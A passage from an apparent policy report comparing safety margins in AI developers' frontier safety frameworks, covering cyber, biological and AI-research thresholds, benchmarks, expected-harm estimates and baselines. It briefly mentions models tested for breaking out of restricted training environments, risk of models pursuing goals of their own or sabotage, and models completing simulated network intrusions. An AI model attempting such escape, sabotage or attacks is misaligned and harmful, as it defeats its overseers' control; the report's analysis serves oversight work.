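| Meta | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Outcome | What attackers could do without the model | High and moderate risk levels | Yes |
| Microsoft | A rating on a four-step qualitative scale, with "critical" at the top | Capability | – | Low, medium and high | Yes |
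| Amazon | Offensive abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Capability | – | – | Yes |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | Mainly benchmark scores | – | – | No |

None of this wording specifies a required margin. Several companies have lower levels, but these have no defined distance between them, and neither do the risk labels that the EU Code permits.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so there is no margin to measure. In its May 2025 policy, it acknowledged that advanced cyber abilities "could pose serious risks", but had not decided on a threshold. It dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still runs cyber evaluations, but no result commits it to adding safeguards.

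Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. A model could still cross one and not the other. Suppose a model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened network, but few criminals can afford the computing time and the typical victim loses little. The model reaches High because it has the ability OpenAI describes. It may not reach Google DeepMind's level, which requires the extra attacks to add up to severe harm. To measure a model's distance from an outcome threshold like Google DeepMind's, a developer has to estimate how attackers will behave as well as what the model can do, and allow separately for error in each estimate. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

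Biological thresholds are easier to compare. If a model gave a science graduate substantial help in making a known biological weapon, OpenAI would rate the model High. Anthropic would place it over the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, if the weapon could do catastrophic damage. Microsoft would also rate it high, one step below its top rating. But OpenAI requires "meaningful" help, Anthropic requires that the model "significantly help", and Microsoft requires "meaningful uplift". None of the three quantifies its wording, so two companies could reach different conclusions from the same experiment.

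Their baselines differ as well. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. These three baselines are fixed, but Microsoft's moves because its lowest rating covers answers that contain only information that is already public.

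Companies can also change their thresholds. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list revised thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Changing a threshold changes the developer's achieved margin, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic at least publishes a log of such changes, so outsiders can recalculate the margin where the wording allows it.

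### A margin in effective compute

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a "scaling buffer" of six in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic's tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. This is a safety factor of 6 on what goes into training a model rather than on what the model can do.

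To establish such a buffer, testers need to predict how well a model trained with six times the effective compute would do on dangerous tasks. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy history that it could not do this with confidence. In October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

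The same review found that Anthropic, which had promised to test every three months, finished one round three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting its best attempt. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months so that its testers would not have to rush. This reduced the error from rushed testing but added another source of error, because models have more time to improve between tests. Under its current policy, the company relies on recurring Risk Reports, which cover capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

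Google DeepMind began with a similar rule. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It later replaced these figures with a commitment to test regularly, but kept its early-warning evaluation, a test with an *alert threshold* below the critical capability level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company has to start preparing. Of all the forms in use, this comes closest to the number line with an alert level and a capability threshold. Outsiders still can't measure the distance between the two levels, because the alert threshold is a test result and the critical level is an amount of expected harm.

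### Benchmark cut-offs

A developer can avoid that mismatch by making the threshold itself a score. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller company that develops coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the developers it surveyed. Anyone with the same benchmark and access to the model can check whether it has reached such a cut-off. But a precise cut-off doesn't by itself establish a safety margin. Suppose a company acts when its model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. Whether this leaves a margin depends on how a model that could help build a weapon would score. If such a model would score 90%, the company acts early, but if it would score 55%, the company acts too late.

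OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests basing capability thresholds for the whole industry on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Progress past each threshold would be conditional on adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

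### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Some developers treat a model as over the threshold when they can't show that it is under it. This precaution can work without a fixed alert level, because the margin depends on how uncertain the test is. In the earlier example, the invented threshold was 40 hours. If a model's measured time horizon is 20 hours but the true figure could be three times as high, the model might reach 60 hours, and the developer has to act. If better testing shows that the true figure is at most 1.5 times the measured one, or 30 hours, the developer can show that the model is under the threshold. In effect, the alert level is about 13 hours with the poor test and 27 with the better one, so developers have a reason to improve their tests if they want to avoid acting sooner.

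OpenAI has used this approach repeatedly. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took the precaution of treating it as High in biology. In February 2026 it did the same in cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it launched as High in that category.

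On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

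The precaution gave OpenAI 25 days' notice before it was sure. The extra time was useful because the Critical level calls for safeguards during development, and these take work to build. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. But the 25 days measure how long OpenAI needed to gather evidence, not how far Astra was below the threshold, which it may already have crossed when the company first raised the alarm.

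Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic's policy required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required anyway, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

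Both responses are defensible, but they are hard to compare because neither company's verdict shows how uncertain its staff were. "Cannot rule out" might mean that staff see a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold, or a 40% chance. One developer could require near certainty before ruling out a capability and another only a strong impression, yet both could describe their rule in the same words.

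### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic has come close to its current threshold for AI research, which it expresses in numbers. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It compares the rate with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

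The measurements were very close to the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After a longer investigation, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

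METR's comparison isn't identical to the one in Anthropic's policy, but it puts the central estimate just below the limit. The achieved safety factor at that estimate is 2 / 1.9, or about 1.05, and the upper end of the interval is well above the limit. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

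The words "observe or expect" serve as a margin because they let Anthropic act on a forecast. It has good reason to do so, since benchmarks record progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic conceded in an earlier version of the same filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

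Whether a company acts early also depends on what the threshold requires it to do. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It does not promise to halt, and in November it was still "evaluating the implications". In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges a gap below the threshold and says it may be sensible to add what would in effect be alert levels: earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding measures.

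### Margins on safeguards

Developers reveal even less about how far their safeguards exceed what is needed. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic requires the filters that screen for dangerous content to be at least as robust as the first version it introduced. This prevents the company from weakening its protection, but the margin can still shrink as attackers improve. For the AI research threshold, it has a more demanding goal: its internal testers should become better at finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. If the company achieved this, it would have some reason to think that its own tests were harder than future attacks, which a margin on safeguards requires.

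OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from there to outside users. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. It uses several layers so that one failure does not leave a model unguarded, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the restricted environments in which it trains them. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. This is evidence that the reviews can delay a release, though outsiders still cannot tell how close any approved model came to failing one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, had already criticized the framework's sections on safeguards for specifying no level of assurance.

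### What outside assessors found

METR's survey covers twelve companies. It breaks their policies into nine elements, quotes the relevant passages and counts how many policies contain each one:

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
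| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

All seven companies compared here have capability thresholds, and all but xAI have commitments on elicitation and test timing. These are among the nine elements METR checks for, which do not include a safety margin. METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is, so thresholds that xAI "may utilize" count the same as OpenAI's commitment to withhold a model until it has safeguards.

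*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

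Risk analysis and evaluation is the part most relevant to margins. It covers how much risk a company will accept and what level of protection each measured level of capability requires. Stelling and colleagues argue that these thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The median score for this part was 17%, and the combined best practice reached only 39%, the lowest of the four parts, compared with 75% for governance. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy when setting a margin. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

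These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and looked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. They took their standard from a framework that one of them had helped propose, and a company that rejects that framework can dispute the scores. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Oxford-led review of February 2026, also found that frameworks often fail to incorporate safety margins.

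### Why developers want room for judgement

In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility across models and contexts while the understanding of AI risk is still young. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. To address this, it suggests that third parties judge the arguments, ideally for every relevant developer. OpenAI expects that interpreting even shared standards will require some judgement.

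Competition is the other reason. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, adds that the earlier promises were less firm than they seemed, because the company had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers did not make similar ones.

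The argument from competition is about what a company does when it reaches a limit, so it doesn't justify concealing how far away the limit is. A company could report that distance without promising to stop at the limit. Microsoft's argument, like the case for the EU Code's open wording, is a reason not to apply the same number to every model, but it doesn't rule out setting a separate number for each model.

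Anthropic's experience with the scaling buffer is the best evidence for the qualitative approach, because it shows that a company can promise a precise margin without being able to tell whether it has one. But Anthropic accepted rough predictions in 2024 partly because progress was smooth, and it acknowledged that this might change. Two years later, it told investors that it had not noticed a significant acceleration in its own work until after it had happened. That acceleration was a change of pace over time rather than a sudden jump with scale, but either can use up a margin before a developer notices.

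## Choosing the limit and the unit of distance

Anthropic could not tell whether it still had its scaling buffer, because it had measured the buffer in effective compute and had no reliable way to infer from compute how dangerous a model was. A developer that wants a margin it can check has to choose the limit first, and then a scale for measuring a model's distance from it.

### Deriving the limit from a risk threshold

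A *risk threshold* describes how much harm people will accept and how likely that harm may be, for example no more than two extra successful attacks on hospitals a year. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first sets the risk threshold, then builds a *risk model* of how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. It uses the risk model to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without added safeguards.

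Suppose 500 groups a year try to attack a hospital and 1% of them succeed, so there are five successful attacks (all figures are invented). If the risk threshold is two more successful attacks a year, the success rate can rise to 1.4%. The capability threshold is the level of AI capability that would raise the rate that far, and the developer needs a test that can detect it. With 1,000 groups, two more successes would raise the rate from 1% to only 1.2%, so the capability threshold would have to be lower even though no AI model had changed.

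This derivation ties the threshold to the harm people want to prevent. Koessler and colleagues point out that it also lets a company use the same unit for different dangers, so it does not accidentally tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A company that fixes its limit in advance also has less room to decide afterwards that its results are acceptable. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when a company has not tied them to a concrete scenario.

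Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents and the most serious events are rare. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about the attackers. Companies also have an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company may keep a capability threshold that conflicts with its risk estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets a company discard an inconvenient estimate, so the company should publish the estimate and its reasons for distrusting it.

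A risk threshold also needs a defined scope. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, namely debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI developer divided cyber risk into ten scenarios and applied the full limit to each, it would accept ten times the risk. The scope should also specify the type of attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds because they often leave unclear whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

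Vague wording can make a limit useless for measuring distance. Anterola and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that, at face value, "many models already" gave significant help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording. Until then, nobody could say how far a model was from the threshold, because on one reading the model had already passed it.

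### How the units compare

Ideally, equal distances on the scale would mean equal changes in risk, and outsiders could measure those distances. The scale should also not *saturate*, which happens when models reach the top and further improvement no longer shows. None of the usual candidates meets all three requirements.

| Unit | Equal distances mean equal risk? | Can outsiders measure it? | Does it saturate? |
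|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | No | Yes, with the tasks, the test set-up and access to the model | Yes |
| Time horizon | Unproven | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, when models outgrow the longest tasks |
| Measured human uplift | No, but closer to harm | Seldom, because trials are hard to repeat | Yes, if the unaided group already scores well |
| Effective compute | No | Seldom, because companies keep training details private | No |
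| Calendar time to the threshold | No | Only by forecasting | Only if the scale behind the forecast does |
| Distance from a reference model | No | Yes, if they can test both models | Yes, if the underlying test does |
| Expected harm | Yes, by definition | They can recalculate it but not observe it | No |

Benchmark scores are the easiest measure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If a developer sets its threshold at 80% on each of two benchmarks and its model scores 70% on both, the margin is ten points in each case. But if new models gain five points a month on the first benchmark and one point a month on the second, that margin lasts two months on the first and ten on the second. The meaning of ten points also varies within a single benchmark. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them.

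Results from a simulated corporate network, on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests models, show how far a score can drift from danger. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected these results, which allow each attempt 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes):

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
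| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

One Opus model averaged five more steps than the other, but neither completed an attack. Models that averaged another six steps completed several. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged the same number of steps but completed different numbers of attacks, although chance may explain much of that difference because each model had only ten attempts.

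Two results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable either. CyberGym tests how well models exploit real software flaws. In Anterola and colleagues' comparison, the best published success rate on its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but it used a subset of the tasks and its own testing software, so readers can't tell from the two numbers how much of the gap comes from the model.

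A composite index depends less on any one test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty into its Capabilities Index, and can add harder ones as models improve. But an index of general ability may rise without any change in a particular danger. Anthropic also calculates its own version from a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with the public ones.

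The time horizon has a more intuitive unit than a percentage, because an hour of skilled work means something outside the test. But an intuitive unit doesn't show that going from 4 hours to 8 adds as much risk as going from 8 to 16. The measure can also saturate. Anterola and colleagues judged METR's version to be close to saturation in May 2026, because few of its tasks were still beyond the leading models. A developer that set a threshold of 40 hours would first need tasks long enough to measure it.

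Uplift trials measure something closer to the harm, since they compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In Anthropic's trials of biological planning, participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold threshold that the company had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and the later fall may both be noise. The highest possible ratio also depends on how well the unaided group scores. If that group earns 60% of the marks, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, so no model could reach a twofold threshold.

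Training compute is even less directly related to harm, but a company can measure and forecast it before a model exists. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, which is how the EU AI Act uses its figure of 10^25 calculations. With a margin in calendar time, a developer can see how long it has to build safeguards. But if the time horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, a safety factor of 4 would give four months' notice rather than eight. A margin in months is therefore useful only alongside the growth rate it assumes.

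A scale can also use another model as its reference point. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots largely by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. Such grades are easy to understand, but they change if the reference does. A chatbot with 2% unsafe answers has half the rate of a reference with 4%, and one with 0.2% has half the rate of a reference with 0.4%, but the first chatbot gives ten times as many unsafe answers. AILuminate also grades systems with their safeguards on, so it suits a margin on safeguards better than one on capabilities.

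Expected harm is the best unit for deciding where to set the limit, but nobody can observe it, so it works poorly for routine measurement. A developer can use expected harm to set the limit, measure a model's distance from that limit on a capability scale that outsiders can check, and convert the distance into months using a stated rate of capability growth.

### Calculating expected harm from cyberattacks

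Anterola and colleagues attempt the derivation that Koessler and colleagues recommend. For each type of attack, they calculate

```
yearly harm  =  attempted attacks × chance of success × harm per success
added harm   =  yearly harm with AI − yearly harm without AI
```

and then add up the types. They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's frontier AI law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

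For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion a year. With a model as capable as Mythos Preview on a public interface, they assume 10% more attempts. They assume 60% of these extra attempts succeed, because the model completed six out of ten attacks. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. This calculation keeps the success rate of existing attackers at 50%. If that also rose to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion a year.

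Across ten types of attack, from phishing to the sabotage of national infrastructure, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply it by a factor for the release condition:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
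| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted access depends on the attacker, because identity checks stop petty criminals more easily than government agents who pose as legitimate customers.

Only some of these inputs come from outside research. Without AI, cybercrime costs an estimated $500 billion or so a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The completed attacks come from the simulated network, but treating them as a real success rate is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest: how the $500 billion divides among the ten types, how many attempts AI adds, most of the success rates, and every release multiplier. They acknowledge this and call the values illustrative.

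The main conclusion, that a public interface adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, holds under large changes to single inputs. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The calculation leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. This matters because phishing and other common attacks, which defenders may counter best, account for 73% of the total. Even if AI cancelled all the added harm from these attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

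The conclusion is less secure if several inputs are wrong together. Anterola and colleagues also multiply separate estimates for each phase of an attack and get a success rate of 8.4% for the company intrusions, about a seventh of the 60% they use. Applying this lower rate, cancelling the common attacks and taking the lowest estimate of cybercrime reduces the added harm to about $0.55 billion. The result for vetted access is even less secure, since a multiplier about three times too low would put it over the limit. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public interface's to meet the $1 billion figure.

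The $1 billion figure is an awkward limit because the law's property-damage test applies to a single incident, whereas most of the calculated harm comes from many small frauds over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference.

More seriously, the calculation cannot show where the capability threshold lies. Even for a model that completes no full attacks on the network, it gives $49.9 billion of added harm, nearly all from common attacks. By these numbers, the limit is far below the abilities that the network measures.

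### A minimum threshold for cyber capabilities

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on whether a model completes the full 32-step attack at all. It must do so within 100 million tokens, with fixed testing software and a number of trials fixed in advance. No model had done this before 2026, so they treat the first completions as a change in kind. They also argue that companies would find it harder to dispute the difference between no completions and some than a cut-off such as 5%. They call the threshold a *floor*, a minimum that every company would adopt and any company could exceed with a stricter rule.

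The token limit is part of the definition because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and a developer could stay under the threshold simply by testing with fewer.

This floor does not depend on the harm calculation, so it would still hold if every dollar figure were wrong. However, nobody has shown how much risk it permits. Even so, it would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview completed more attacks than GPT-5.5 but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

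The leading developers cannot use the floor as a limit with a margin beneath it, because their models had crossed it before it was proposed. Anterola and colleagues accept that the question now is about higher levels, such as finding unknown flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended networks. They propose a series of floors for these, but define only the first one fully. A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how far below it a model is. Developers still below the floor could base an alert level on the average number of steps, for example by acting at 11, as long as they allow for the loose relationship between steps and completed attacks.

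### No defensible floor for biological weapons

In principle, the same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI currently helps most with information, while the hardest stages depend on materials and practical laboratory skill. If planning succeeded half the time and the later stages together succeeded 1% of the time, even perfect help with planning would only raise the chance of a complete attack from 0.5% to 1%.

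This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. Some stages offer several routes, and an attacker who can try two independent routes with a 10% chance each has a 19% chance of completing the stage. Laboratory automation and design software may also weaken the practical barriers that now keep the overall chance of success low.

The formula fails for biological attacks because there is too little data. In cyber, researchers can check their assumptions against breach reports and simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they occur or succeed, so expert estimates cannot be checked against real cases. No biological test combines coverage of every step of an attack, room for scores to improve and validation across companies. On one widely used test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%. Models would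 therefore already have crossed a threshold set at expert level, but that would not show that anyone could complete an attack.

Anterola and colleagues describe only what a future floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and simulations would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. The floor would apply if, on a cautious reading of the results, the model raised the overall chance of success by more than a set ratio, such as two, and helped at the stages that now hold attackers back. This floor would still be lenient compared with California's law, because its scenarios involve mass casualties and the law refers to 50 deaths. Until the estimates exist, any numerical margin that a developer reports for biological risk is a distance from a test score.

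### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm and measure the rate of progress instead. They take the gain in a company's score on the Epoch index between two of its leading models and divide it by the time between releases:

```
rate  =  (new score − old score) / time between releases
```

A company crosses the floor if this rate is at least five times its earlier trend over at least three months. The trend comes from a fixed period, such as 2024, because including recent models would raise the trend if progress had accelerated, making the acceleration harder to detect.

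Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate was about 16.4 points a year, so progress had become 2.66 times as fast. Mythos Preview's safety factor was therefore 5 / 2.66, or about 1.9, which was under the floor.

Anterola and colleagues present the floor as the least that the companies have already accepted. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's refers to double speed, which Anterola and colleagues assume lasts a year. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months, and a year at double speed gains the same amount. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either threshold.

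The two rules agree only for those exact durations. A company that advanced at four times its trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress and never cross the proposed floor, although it would be far beyond Anthropic's threshold. A floor on accumulated extra progress would cover this case. The measure also lags behind the research, as any benchmark does, and does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress deserves precautions whatever its cause.

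### Which baseline to subtract

The harm calculation subtracts the harm expected in a world without AI. Many developers use a different baseline, which can change whether a model passes. Suppose people complete 20% of a dangerous task with a search engine, 35% with last year's AI model and 42% with the new one. The new model's uplift, measured as the ratio of completion rates, is 2.1 over the search engine and 1.2 over last year's model. If the threshold is 2, the new model fails when compared with the search engine but passes easily when compared with last year's model.

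A model's marginal risk depends on whether its developer compares it with a world without AI, the tools people already have, the developer's own previous model or rivals' models. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, safety frameworks are most useful where a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. A developer should not count an answer as dangerous if any library could supply it. But comparing a model with existing tools becomes a problem when those tools include recently released AI models.

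*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies referred to rivals' models in their frameworks, directly or by implication. Meta's wording was logically the most permissive, because a model met Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be essential to the catastrophe, so on a literal reading neither would cross the threshold.

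The case for comparing with rivals is that costly safeguards achieve little if attackers can use an equally capable, unprotected model. Williams and colleagues answer that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents differ from attacks because their harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, even though it struggles to judge its own. If two companies each promise, as OpenAI does, to stay more protective than any rival whose weakness they cite, neither can justify offering less protection than the other, but a third company that makes no such promise can lead both to lower theirs.

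Small increases in expected harm add up even without a race. In the following invented series, expected harm without AI is $1,000 million a year, and a new model passes if it adds no more than $100 million.

| Release | Total expected harm ($ million) | Added to the previous release | Verdict | Added to a world without AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 90 | Pass | 90 | Pass |
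| 2 | 1,170 | 80 | Pass | 170 | Fail |
| 3 | 1,265 | 95 | Pass | 265 | Fail |
| 4 | 1,350 | 85 | Pass | 350 | Fail |
| 5 | 1,440 | 90 | Pass | 440 | Fail |

Every release passes against the moving baseline with some margin to spare, while the total rises by 44%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use. Ziosi and colleagues describe how European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. These regulators require each new system to be at least as safe, which does not let danger increase a little with each one.

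A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Each year it becomes harder to estimate what the risk would be in a world without AI, and a developer may have to withhold a model that would barely change what attackers can do. But a margin requires a threshold that doesn't move, and only a fixed baseline provides one. A developer can report its marginal risk relative to rivals' models as a second figure, and should give both figures in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

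Fixing the baseline does not limit the total if each developer counts only its own model. Five companies that each add $90 million to a world without AI would all pass, and together could add $450 million. To prevent that, someone has to set a combined limit and divide it among the developers, which no single developer can do.

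## Allowing for test error and under-elicitation

After a developer has set a limit and a unit, it has to test its model, and a test gives only an estimate of the model's capability. Some of the error is due to chance. For example, a model that solves 30% of one set of tasks might solve 26% or 35% of another equally hard set. The rest comes from the test conditions, and poor conditions usually make the score too low. A developer can calculate an allowance for chance from the number of tasks, but it has to run more tests to size an allowance for poor elicitation.

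### Guard bands

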